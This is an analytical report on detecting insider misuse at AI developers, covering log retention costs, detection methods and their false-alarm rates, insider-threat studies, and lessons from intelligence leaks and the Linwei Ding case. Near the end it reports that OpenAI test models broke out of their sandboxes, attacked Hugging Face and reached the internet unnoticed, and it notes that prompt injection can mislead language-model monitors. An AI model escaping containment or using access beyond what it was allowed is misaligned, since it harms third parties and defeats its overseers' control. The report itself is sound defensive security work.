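The following estimate is for a developer with 3,000 staff, 12,500 servers and 100 cameras. All the quantities are assumptions, and the estimate does not account for compression.

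| Records | Daily volume | Per day | Kept for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive actions | 10 million records of 2 kilobytes | 20 GB | 5 years | 37 TB |
| Prompts and answers | 5 million new tokens per employee, at 4 bytes each | 60 GB | 2 years | 44 TB |
| Network transfers | 1 billion records of 100 bytes | 100 GB | 2 years | 73 TB |
| Ordinary server logs | 2 records of 500 bytes per server per second | 1,080 GB | 1 year | 394 TB |
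| Video | 4 megabits per camera per second | 4,320 GB | 90 days | 389 TB |

The records total about 940 terabytes, or nearly 1,900 with a second copy in another building. If archive storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the two copies would cost around $37,000 a month. Keeping the latest six months of everything except video in a searchable system takes another 230 terabytes. If that storage costs ten times as much per terabyte, it would add $46,000 a month, more than the whole archive. Storage would then cost about $1 million a year in total, excluding staff to run the system and read the records.

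The least certain assumption is the rate at which the servers write records. At 20 records per second instead of two, each copy of the archive would grow to about 4.5 petabytes, and the company would have good reason to keep ordinary server logs for less time or keep only a sample. Records of sensitive actions make up only 4 per cent of the original total. Keeping them for ten years instead of five would add 37 terabytes per copy, which would cost less than $1,500 a month for both copies.

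## Detecting misuse in the records

A developer with a complete and well-protected archive still has to find any misuse in it. One theft may be hidden among ten million sensitive actions a day, and each step of it may look like ordinary work. Companies usually combine several detection methods, because each misses different kinds of misuse.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks an audit record, or a count of records, against a condition written in advance. If the condition is met, the rule raises an alert, and the analyst who receives it can see exactly why. A developer might have rules for a checkpoint export without an approved ticket, a login by someone on leave, or a change to logging settings.

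Simple rules could have detected much of what the FBI alleged in the Twitter case. Alzabarah allegedly opened more than 5,000 accounts, at an average of one every 7.6 seconds. At that rate, a limit of 200 accounts a day would have raised an alert after about 25 minutes.

A rule detects only what its author thought of, and thresholds go out of date. If a support team starts handling 300 accounts a day, staff may raise the threshold to 1,000 to stop the alerts and never lower it. Rules work best for actions that rarely have an innocent explanation. A company can make more actions fit this description by changing its procedures. For example, if it requires a ticket for every export, an export without one is suspicious.

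### Comparison with past behaviour

Software can help detect misuse that no rule covers by learning what is normal from weeks of records and scoring each new day's activity by how unusual it is. Analysts then review the highest-scoring days first.

A team's records may explain an unusual change in one person's activity. Suppose an engineer reads an average of 40 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and one day reads 90. That is five standard deviations above average and looks alarming, but it is probably harmless if everyone on the engineer's team started a new evaluation that morning and also read about 90 gigabytes.

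This method is weakest for people without a useful history. New staff have none, and if someone has misused their access since their first week, the software will treat the misuse as normal. Someone with a unique job will look unusual compared with any team.

### Decoy files

A decoy might be a fake checkpoint with a tempting name. Honest staff have no reason to open it, so decoys can have far higher precision (the share of alerts that are real misuse) than the other methods.

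Decoys work best against people who browse or copy in bulk. If 5 of the 200 files in a folder are decoys and a snooper opens 20 files at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is about 41 per cent. Copying the whole folder is certain to trigger an alert, but decoys will not detect someone who opens only a file they already know about.

Backup programs, search tools and AI agents exploring a folder may also open decoys. The company should exempt the known programs from alerts and trace each agent's access to the person who started it. It should hide the list of decoys from storage administrators.

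### Limits on outbound data

Network equipment can count the bytes leaving the area that holds the weights. When the total passes a threshold, an alarm alerts staff, whereas a limit slows or blocks the transfer. An alarm alone may come too late, because a two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) reconstructs a generic AI developer's controls from public documents and questions whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast AI agents act. With that delay, staff would learn of this transfer only after it had finished. If the company capped outbound traffic at 100 megabits per second, the same copy would take 44 hours, which would give staff time to respond.

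An alarm threshold low enough to catch small thefts is usually low enough for routine transfers to set it off too. The company should therefore keep running totals of transfers for each person and each model over weeks as well as hours.

### Language models as readers

Rules and statistics handle ordinary language badly, so some evidence has to be read. A company can give a language model several days of a person's logs, messages or prompts and ask for a score or a short verdict that cites particular records. Carlucci and colleagues assume a layered version of this for monitoring AI agents, in which software flags activity, further filters and summaries narrow it down, and people examine a minority of cases in depth.

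Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to having a model read every record. The hypothetical developer in the storage estimate produced 15 billion tokens of prompts and answers a day. If a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens read, reading everything once would cost $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year.

The model may misinterpret a joke or cite a record that doesn't support its verdict, and prompt injection can mislead it. Its mistakes are also fluently written, so a busy analyst may accept a false accusation too easily.

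### Two insiders among 5,000 staff

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, two of whom misuse their access in a given month. A detector catches 90 per cent of misusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average it produces 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alerts and 4,998 × 0.01 = 50 false ones, so its precision is

1.8 / (1.8 + 50) = 3.5 per cent

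About 28 of every 29 people the detector flags have done nothing wrong. To reach a precision of 50 per cent, it would have to flag only one in about 2,800 innocent people.

A detector with a precision of 3.5 per cent can still be useful. If an analyst can clear most people in an hour by checking a work ticket, 52 alerts a month take about 52 hours, which is reasonable for a 90 per cent chance of catching each misuser. Suspending people on the strength of such an alert would be indefensible. The workload would be much larger if the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of staff every working day instead of every month. It would then produce about 1,050 false alerts a month, enough to occupy six or seven analysts full-time.

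A second signal can help enormously. The table assumes that it has the same 90 and 1 per cent rates as the first.

| When the company investigates | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Both signals, independent | 1.62 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Both signals, when 30% of innocent people with one also have the other | 1.62 | 15 | 10% |
| Both signals, when they always occur together | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
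| Either signal, independent | 1.98 | 99 | 2% |

Requiring two independent signals raises precision to 76 per cent but lowers the chance of catching each misuser from 90 to 81 per cent. Most of the gain in precision disappears if the same innocent activity triggers both signals. A large read from the checkpoint store and a large transfer across the network work poorly together, because every legitimate copy produces both. A large read and a missing work ticket work better, because a legitimate copy should normally have a ticket. Companies should measure how often innocent activity by their own staff triggers both signals before relying on figures that assume the signals are independent.

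### PRODIGAL

The best public test on real employees' records comes from PRODIGAL, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers had records from about 5,500 people at an unnamed company, whose computers logged around 1,000 actions per person per day. They removed the names and treated all the real activity as legitimate. An independent red team, acting as the attacker, added invented misuse to the records of suitable employees. The researchers learned which records had been altered only after their software had ranked everyone.

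Many such studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen day of misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A high AUC can be misleading when misuse is rare. With an AUC of 0.87, an average of 13 per cent of normal days score higher than a day of misuse. In a month with 150,000 days of individual activity, 19,500 normal days would come before the average day of misuse on the analyst's list.

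*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports 484 experiments on two months of data. In October 2012, the red team's misuse covered 44 days of individual activity. A general anomaly detector had an excellent AUC of 0.979 but ranked only two of those days in its top 50. Another detector, designed to find a ringleader recruiting colleagues to steal company secrets, had an AUC of 0.789 but ranked six in its top 50. The ringleader detector would therefore be better for an analyst with time for 50 reviews, but the general one would be much better for an analyst with time for 5,000, finding 37 of the 44 days compared with 15.

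Senator and colleagues also compared ways of defining normal behaviour. Ranking each day of a person's activity against that person's other days worked best on their data.

The follow-up, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017), covered 16 months and 54 inserted cases based on 28 scenarios. The best detector changed from month to month, and the researchers could not tell which it was until they learned which cases had been inserted. They therefore combined detectors automatically, starting with the one closest to the consensus and adding others that were as different from it as possible without weakening the agreement. The combination's AUC was typically within 5 per cent of the best single detector's. The combination also usually beat detectors built for the particular crime, which often ranked a few days of misuse very highly and missed the rest.

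A detector may need to rank only a few of an insider's days highly, because an investigator can start with one suspicious day and look for related activity. In October 2012, the red team inserted actions by two groups of three people who were stealing material to start their own company. These actions made up about half a per cent of each person's activity that month. The best detector ranked one group's most suspicious day 17th and the other's 13th out of roughly 150,000.

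These results are encouraging for finding leads, but they don't show how many alerts would be false in practice. Goldberg and colleagues couldn't measure true precision because they didn't know whether any of the real employees were misusing their access. PRODIGAL was also slow. The longest times for loading the company's data, preparing it and running the detectors add up to 19 days for a month of records. Faster computers would help, but a company that wants to stop an export needs a separate control that acts within seconds.

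### CERT and the language-model tests

Few companies will share their staff's records, so most researchers use simulated ones. They usually choose a set of company logs simulated by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. The logs cover logins, files, emails, web use and connected devices. The simulation's designers scripted the insiders' misuse, so researchers know who did what.

Scores on this data can be very high. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, reports that Audit-LLM, a system of cooperating language-model agents, was 96.1 per cent accurate on one version of the CERT data and 95.9 per cent accurate on another. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how common misuse was in the test. In the company with two insiders among 5,000 staff, a program that never flagged anyone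 would be 99.96 per cent accurate.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites an experiment that tested existing detectors on CERT and a newer simulated dataset, ChimeraLog, which includes 15 types of insider attack. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of misuse found and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog. Both datasets are simulated, so moving to a real company's records could easily cause a larger drop.

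A detector may also learn to identify unusual people instead of unusual behaviour. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on staff in the CERT dataset who had no recorded misuse, and treated days that the model predicted badly as suspicious. The text for each day included the person's place in the organisation and a simulated personality profile. When Angdembay compared each insider's days of misuse with the same person's normal days, the AUC was 0.684. Scoring only the predictions about behaviour raised the AUC to 0.851 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

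Most evaluations compare misuse with everybody's normal days, and in this data 99.53 per cent of those comparisons were between different people. A detector can therefore do well without being very good at identifying the day on which a person did something wrong. Developers that buy a detector should also ask for results that compare each person's misuse only with that person's own normal days.

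Angdembay also tested explanations that point to patterns inside the model. To check that a pattern matters, researchers remove it and compare the effect with that of a similar change that leaves the pattern in place. The result depended heavily on how they measured similarity. In 33 of 34 runs, moving at most 18 per cent of the way from one standard measure to another removed more than half of the apparent effect or reversed it. Such an explanation may help an analyst decide where to look, but it is far too unreliable to use as evidence against an employee.

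Flynt's own test was closer to an investigator's job. Ten language models read 2,904 records from 51 simulated days. Of those records, 106 came from misuse by three employees, one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. Eight of the models got the same F1 score, 0.80, when picking out suspicious activity, but their final verdicts scored either 0.80 or a perfect 1.0. A model that misses one culprit and accuses nobody else scores 0.80, so the difference could be a single missed employee.

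The differences in false alarms were more informative, because models with equally accurate verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how much ordinary activity they flagged. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee by phone and then logged in to the employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but blamed the victim, a serious mistake for a company that needs to know who was responsible as well as that an attack occurred.

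Flynt also found a drawback to requiring two signals. The careless employee had put a password in code, which produced only one kind of evidence, so a two-signal rule could never have escalated the case. The company can avoid this by letting any one of a few serious events, such as an exposed password or an unapproved export, trigger an investigation on its own.

The frequency of misuse in the test data matters as much as the data's realism. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) describes invented system logs in which insider threats make up 1 per cent of entries. If 1 per cent of the 5,000 staff were misusing their access, the detector's precision would rise from 3.5 per cent to 48 per cent without any improvement in the detector itself.

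Results on synthetic data are useful for rejecting poor detectors and for comparing models on the same task, but not for predicting how many alerts a developer will get or how many will point to real misuse. To find that out, a developer can copy PRODIGAL's method and insert staged misuse into its own records without telling the analysts. Reading a random sample of sessions that raised no alert would give it some idea of what its detectors miss.

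### How cases come to light

People often report insider wrongdoing before software detects it. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people enriched themselves by misusing their employer's resources. Tips led to the detection of 43 per cent of cases, internal audit 15 per cent, management review 13 per cent, automated monitoring of transactions or data 3 per cent, and surveillance 2 per cent.

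Monitoring may still be useful despite these figures. Frauds discovered through a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with seven for those found by automated monitoring and six for those found by surveillance. Some of that difference may be because software is better at detecting simple frauds, which might have been short anyway.

The cases are also a selective sample. According to the methodology page for ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), each investigator described the largest fraud they had recently investigated, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who did it. The sample therefore excludes undiscovered and unsolved frauds.

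Tips may be less common when someone steals model weights than when someone commits fraud. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips in the fraud cases, but customers supplied 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent, often perhaps because they had lost money or seen a strange invoice. Customers don't lose money when someone copies weights. Colleagues are more likely to notice something unusual, such as a person repeatedly asking about a project they don't work on.

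A developer should give staff and contractors an easy way to report concerns. Web forms and email have both overtaken telephone hotlines in figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Of the people who didn't use a formal channel, 32 per cent went first to their direct supervisor, so supervisors need to know where to send a report and what evidence to preserve.

ACFE also found that 84 per cent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Its press release *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) gives financial troubles and living beyond one's means as examples. Such signs may add something to an existing inquiry, but they are a very poor way to start one, because insiders are rare and honest staff can show the same signs. If 20 per cent of honest staff did, a company with two insiders among 5,000 staff that suspected everyone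 with a warning sign would suspect about 1,000 innocent people and, on average, fewer than two guilty ones.

### When research looks like misuse

Normal behaviour is unusually hard to define in AI research. A hardware fault may stop a training run at three in the morning, and the engineer on call then logs in from home, reads a checkpoint of several terabytes and restarts the job on different machines. The odd hour, the large read and the unfamiliar machines all result from the same fault, so multiplying their false-alarm rates as if they were independent signals would make the engineer look almost certainly guilty.

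Work also changes quickly. A team might move hardly any data for two months, then copy dozens of checkpoints in the week before a release. If the software learns from that week, it will treat large copies as normal for some time afterwards. If staff turn off the alerts to get through the release, they may forget to turn them back on. Carlucci and colleagues warn that routine variation in how people work can gradually make safeguards less well calibrated.

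Misuse is hardest to detect in safety testing, because testers deliberately ask a model for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose that, for the developer with 800 helpful-only sessions a week, 600 are legitimate tests with dangerous requests and four are misuse. A language model that recognises 95 per cent of dangerous requests would flag about 570 tests and four cases of misuse, so less than 1 per cent of the flagged sessions would be misuse. Recognising every dangerous request would not raise that share, because testers and people misusing the model may make identical requests.

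Companies can make legitimate work easier to recognise by having staff declare its purpose in advance. For a safety test, the declaration could list the testers, the model, the subjects, the dates and the expected number of sessions. If 97 per cent of the legitimate tests match a declaration and three of the four sessions involving misuse don't, the company can limit its investigations to flagged sessions without a match. That would leave about 17 false alerts and three true ones, a precision of roughly 14 per cent. For the engineer on call, the rota and job number would account for when and why they read the data. Senator and colleagues thought that distinguishing malicious insiders from honest staff would often require records such as project assignments, work hours and locations.

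Narrower access also makes misuse easier to detect. If 300 researchers can read finished checkpoints but only 20 need to in a given month, the company can revoke access for the other 280 until they need it. It then has far fewer people's reading habits to model. If one of the 280 tries to read a checkpoint anyway, the storage system refuses and logs the attempt, which is worth asking about.

Researchers may reasonably object that they can't always say in advance which files or prompts they will need. If declarations are slow to change, people will make them so broad that they cover almost anything. The company should let staff extend a declaration in a minute or two, with a reason and an automatic end date, and have someone review the broadest declarations. An insider whose job is safety testing can also use a declaration to hide misuse. The fourth bad session in the example matched a declaration,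 so analysts still need to read some declared tests in full.

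## Gaps in coverage

A company can log billions of events a day and still have coverage gaps. A system may have no sensor, or its sensor may record an action without identifying who took it. Sometimes a record exists, but nobody reads it, the company deletes it too soon, or investigators can't connect it to other records. Some people may also be exempt from monitoring. Inquiries into four US intelligence leaks and a trial of a Google engineer, all involving people with authorised access, provide examples of these gaps.

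### Systems that record nothing

In spring 2016, a CIA employee stole hacking tools from the network where the agency developed them. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), that network had no user activity monitoring and no robust server auditing. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. If the thief had quietly given them to a foreign state, the task force wrote, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

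Without those records, the CIA could only estimate that it had lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The task force concluded with only moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, partly because that folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. An AI developer without storage logs would similarly have to guess which checkpoints a thief had taken.

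The network complied with all the CIA's requirements at the time. The agency had put safeguards on its main office network, but operational units ran their own "mission systems" and largely decided how to police them. Many AI developers probably have a similar division, where an IT department manages laptops and email and research teams manage the cluster. An audit that covers only the IT department's systems could find nothing wrong even if no one is monitoring the cluster.

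The task force also found that no single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure. It recommended splitting the most sensitive tools, and the people with access to them, into separate compartments.

### Actions without a name

Users of the CIA network shared administrator passwords, so even a good server log could have traced many actions only to a group. ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security* reports that lawyers for Joshua Schulte, the former CIA employee charged with the Vault 7 theft, argued that hundreds of employees and contractors might have had access to the same information. Individual accounts would have made that defence much harder to raise, though a jury still convicted him in 2022.

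Borrowed credentials cause the same problem. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), removed about 1.5 million classified documents in 2012 and 2013. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) found that he had asked several colleagues for their credentials to get information he couldn't access himself. Anything he did with those credentials would have appeared in the logs under a colleague's name.

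A company can fix this by giving each administrator a personal account and requiring a physical security key as well as a password. Intelligence agencies were slow to do so. The House Intelligence Committee reports that in August 2016 the CIA's inspector general found the agency had not yet introduced a second proof of identity for either general users or privileged users, who have special powers over a system. The NSA had not extended its own version to all high-risk users. If a company needs a shared account for emergencies, it can keep the password sealed and record who opens it.

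### Records that nobody reads

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for the Soviet Union and later Russia at intervals between 1979 and 2001. In his last years of spying, he used the FBI's computerised case system to follow its most sensitive espionage investigations, including the search for him. He also searched repeatedly for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged material with his handlers.

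The system could produce an audit trail of these searches, but according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the FBI reviewed such trails only after somebody had made an allegation. The inspector general concluded that an audit would have identified Hanssen as someone worth investigating. Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great.

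A simple rule could have raised an alert whenever employees searched for information about themselves. Some honest employees would have triggered it out of curiosity, but few of them would also have searched for the same obscure street corners. An AI developer could use a similar rule for searches of its security team's case files.

After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI created a Security Division, began giving staff polygraph tests as part of their five-yearly background checks, and started a programme for recording security incidents. Its auditing improved less. In August 2003, the agents in charge of each case, rather than independent auditors, still reviewed who had opened their files, and they got no immediate notice of unauthorised access attempts. The FBI told the inspector general that improving the old system made little business sense because a replacement was due that December. CBS News'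 *FBI's Internal Security Lacking* reports that major weaknesses remained more than six years after the arrest. The FBI had only recently agreed to set up a unit to find spies in its own ranks, which was the inspector general's first recommendation in 2003.

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's large transfers didn't trigger them because moving large amounts of data was part of his job. He began mass downloads in July 2012, almost 11 months before the first newspaper story appeared. During that time, another administrator noticed how much space Snowden was using on his network drive and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. It might have been less convincing if the administrator had been able to compare the files with a work order.

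The House Intelligence Committee thought a few fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took: automatically detecting malicious use of bulk-download tools, disabling drives and ports for staff who didn't need them, and requiring a second person to approve transfers to removable media. The Century Foundation published a response that called the committee's summary one-sided and contemptuous of fact, so the committee's judgements about Snowden's character need caution. Its findings about unfinished security work have better support, because the Defense Department's inspector general reported many of the same problems.

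### What colleagues saw

Gaps can also arise when staff don't report a colleague's behaviour. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. The Air Force Inspector General found that people in his unit had known of as many as four instances of questionable behaviour, and that some of them deliberately withheld the full details from security officials. The unit also had no controls for monitoring what its night shift printed, so there were no print records that someone might have questioned.

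The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). It relieved the wing's commander and removed the intelligence group from its mission, which other Air Force organisations took over. MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* says the Air Force listed steps to regulate access to classified data more closely.

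Punishing people who kept quiet may encourage others to speak up, but it could also discourage someone who has already waited too long from reporting at all. A developer can reduce that risk by accepting late reports without automatic punishment. It should also record what the security team did with each report so that warnings don't get lost.

### Records that cannot be joined

Hanssen committed many security breaches that each looked minor on their own. He broke into colleagues' hard drives and told managers he was demonstrating a security flaw. Years later, FBI computer specialists found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, which he said he needed to connect a printer. The specialists wrote up the incident and referred it to a security manager, but nobody put it in his personnel or security file. A supervisor who looked up his history would have found neither event.

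A search for a spy normally begins with a list of everyone who knew about the compromised operation, and the FBI also often couldn't produce one. It spent a long time investigating a CIA employee whom it later exonerated. The inspector general blamed that mistake on investigators who were too committed to their theory, but they could have tested the theory against a reliable access list.

A security check can also miss information that is recorded later. When Snowden moved from the CIA to an NSA contractor in 2009, the NSA checked the intelligence agencies' shared database of security clearances about three weeks before a relevant entry appeared in his record. The database did not alert the NSA afterwards. In 2010 the CIA refused him access because of that entry, but in early 2012 he returned to NSA work as a contractor in Hawaii. The committee wasn't sure that an alert would have changed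 the NSA's decision in 2009. The agencies have since fixed the alerting function.

At the CIA, the task force found poor communication between the medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices and line managers. A developer could use the same permanent staff number in every system and have one small team receive security concerns from every department, without the medical or personnel details behind them. Merging all the departments' files would be excessive. Any system that checks a person once should send an alert if the result later changes.

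### People outside the checks

The CIA focused its frequent security reviews and training on privileged users of its office network. It left out privileged users of mission systems and the developers of its hacking tools, some of whom had extraordinary access. An AI company can create the same gap if it relies on job titles to decide whom to watch closely. A researcher who can read every checkpoint may have no administrator rights and so be left off the list. The company should base the list on what each account can reach, and include senior leaders, though monitoring them raises other difficulties.

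After Snowden's leaks, the NSA drew up a set of security improvements called "Secure the Net", which included having fewer privileged users and fewer people authorised to transfer data. Many were incomplete in July 2014, and four were still outstanding in August 2016. That month the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users, effectively reduced their number, or consistently secured its server racks. The NSA had a strong motive and a large budget but still left important work unfinished more than three years after the leaks, so an AI developer should probably expect its own security improvements to take longer than planned.

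### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer mentioned earlier, is the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a network card that speeds up communication between them. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

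While working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started another. *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a Wire China reporter who attended the trial, describes him pitching his start-up to investors on stage in Beijing in November 2023.

Google's monitoring evidently failed to stop the main series of uploads. The March 2024 indictment alleges that Google noticed a later upload in December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned of the Beijing pitch, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. If Google had searched the previous two years of that history after the first alert, it might have found them a few weeks sooner. Companies should routinely run such a search after an alert, because an insider's explanation for one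 transfer may not fit the others.

The indictment also describes a gap in the door records. In December 2023 another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, making it look as though he was at work. Google discovered this by checking camera footage of the entrance. If the company had automatically compared badge scans with the countries staff logged in from, it might have seen the conflict on the first day.

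How long Google kept its records also mattered. If it had kept only 12 months of network history, a search in late December 2023 would have missed every upload before late December 2022, and so more than half of the period in which Ding was copying files.

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count. Ding had not been sentenced when the Justice Department announced the verdict.

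### Where AI developers are exposed

If everyone may read a company's code and documents, one more person reading them doesn't look suspicious. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a messaging service. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work.

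In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including that repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks. An outsider also took details of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI said the intruder had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company, so those channels evidently held sensitive information. A developer's records of who opens sensitive documents should also cover access through search tools and agents.

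**Test environments.** Researchers test new models in sandboxes, isolated computer systems meant to contain whatever a model does. A New York Times story from September 2026, carried by DT Next, reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible, and the company added no security measures. OpenAI's models later broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

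In September OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. When the company reviewed past activity, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time. Some record of these cases must have survived, so at least part of the gap was a failure to check the records sooner. A person misusing the same sandbox might also have gone unnoticed.

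An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster". The spokesperson said it had slowed some AI development while strengthening security in research and testing. Three people told Reuters that staff had often modified sandboxes and other internal tools and had not always tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. Equipment outside the sandbox should record the sandbox's network connections, so that a change inside it can't switch off the logging.

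**Research notebooks.** A notebook is a document in which a researcher runs code a few lines at a time. The central log may show that somebody started a notebook but not what they ran in it. The company can send a copy of every command to the collector. It can also run each notebook under its user's own short-lived credential, as with AI agents, instead of a shared account.

Most servers have a hardware-management interface, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart or repair the machine remotely, even when its operating system is off. Logs from the operating system may therefore miss what technicians do through it. These interfaces need their own network, named accounts and a direct connection to the log collector.

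**Contractors and cloud hosts.** The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a third-party contractor. If a log identifies only the contracting firm, investigators can't tell its staff from intruders. Each contractor's employee needs a personal account that works only on a known device. If a cloud company runs the data centre, the developer's contract should require it to deliver records of door access, repairs and administrator activity continuously, because obtaining them after an incident may take weeks.

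**Personal devices.** A company usually can't see what happens to a file once it reaches an employee's own phone or computer, and often has no right to look. The last useful record is made when the file leaves a company system. The company can allow sensitive documents to open only on its own devices, and log both downloads and refused attempts.

### Finding the gaps

A developer can look for gaps by listing its assets, the actions someone could take on each, and the records each action should produce. The list of models needs particular care. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends including helpful-only models, models for internal work such as monitoring, models that researchers have trained to misbehave, and versions with extra abilities in fields such as cyber security. It notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report grouped models by name, so internal variants of Claude Opus 4.6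 apparently shared one entry. Each variant needs its own entry for logging, because the same query means something different when it is sent to a version without safeguards.

Staff then carry out test actions and check whether the expected records arrive. They should have written permission and use dummy files wherever possible. Only one or two managers know the schedule, so the analysts don't know which events are tests, but someone can still stop an unnecessary emergency response. The following results are invented.

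| Asset and action | Expected record | Tests | Recorded | Recorded with the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint read by a script | Storage log | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Checkpoint read from a notebook | Storage and notebook logs | 40 | 38 | 12 |
| Server restarted through its management interface | Interface log | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Helpful-only model queried from a sandbox | Model-service log | 40 | 34 | 30 |
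| Research document opened on a personal device | Document-service log | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Disk removed by the cloud host's technician | Rack lock, camera and work order | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **180** | **159** | **117** |

The company recorded 159 of the 180 actions (88 per cent) but linked only 117 (65 per cent) to the right person. The notebooks are the best place to start improving identification. If personal credentials let the company identify the user in all 38 recorded notebook reads, the share of actions linked to the right person would rise to 79 per cent.

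The totals are easy to distort. If the testers ran another 360 checkpoint reads by script and the system recorded them all, the share of actions recorded would rise to 96 per cent, but every gap would remain. Managers should therefore look at each row separately and give priority to the actions that could do the most harm.

Logging may still miss some actions even when every test succeeds. If it fails for a share p of actions, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 40 successes out of 40, p could be as high as 7.2 per cent before that chance falls below 5 per cent. To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with the same confidence, the company needs 299 consecutive successes. It can automate that many checkpoint reads, but that many disk removals would be impractical. The tests should also vary the machine, account, software and time of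 day, since 299 identical reads on one server provide little evidence about logging under other conditions.

Other tests can check what happens to a record after it arrives. The company can count how many staged alerts analysts open within an hour. It can also ask investigators to retrieve a test record from 11 months ago, or to find the badge scan and work ticket that match a single storage entry. Staff should repeat the relevant tests whenever someone changes a sandbox, logging program or access rule.

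All of these tests miss assets that nobody put on the list. The House Intelligence Committee found that a workstation set-up then common at the NSA's Hawaii site had left a loophole, and saw no evidence that the agency knew about it. To find unlisted equipment, a developer can compare records that different departments keep separately. If purchasing records show 12,500 servers, the log collector has received logs from 12,380 in the past day, and technicians have 45 switched off for repair, the developer needs to find out what the other 75 are doing. It can also compare cloud bills with its list of cloud accounts, and payroll and contractor lists with active logins.

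## Reconstructing an incident

An alert or a colleague's tip gives a company one suspicious fact. To act on it fairly, the company has to work out who did what and what they took, and acknowledge what it can't find out. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident broadly enough to include violations of a company's acceptable-use policy, so an employee who misuses valid access has caused an incident even if nobody broke in.

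The previous edition dates from 2012, when most incidents were narrow and over within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues say that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also dropped the step-by-step instructions because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations, so an AI developer has to write its own procedure.

### Forensic readiness

Forensic readiness means preparing before an incident so that investigators can get reliable evidence quickly and at a reasonable cost. A developer needs a list of every log and camera, showing who runs each one, how long its records are kept and how accurate its clock is. It also needs a tested way to suspend deletion everywhere at once, and a rule about who may open an employee's records.

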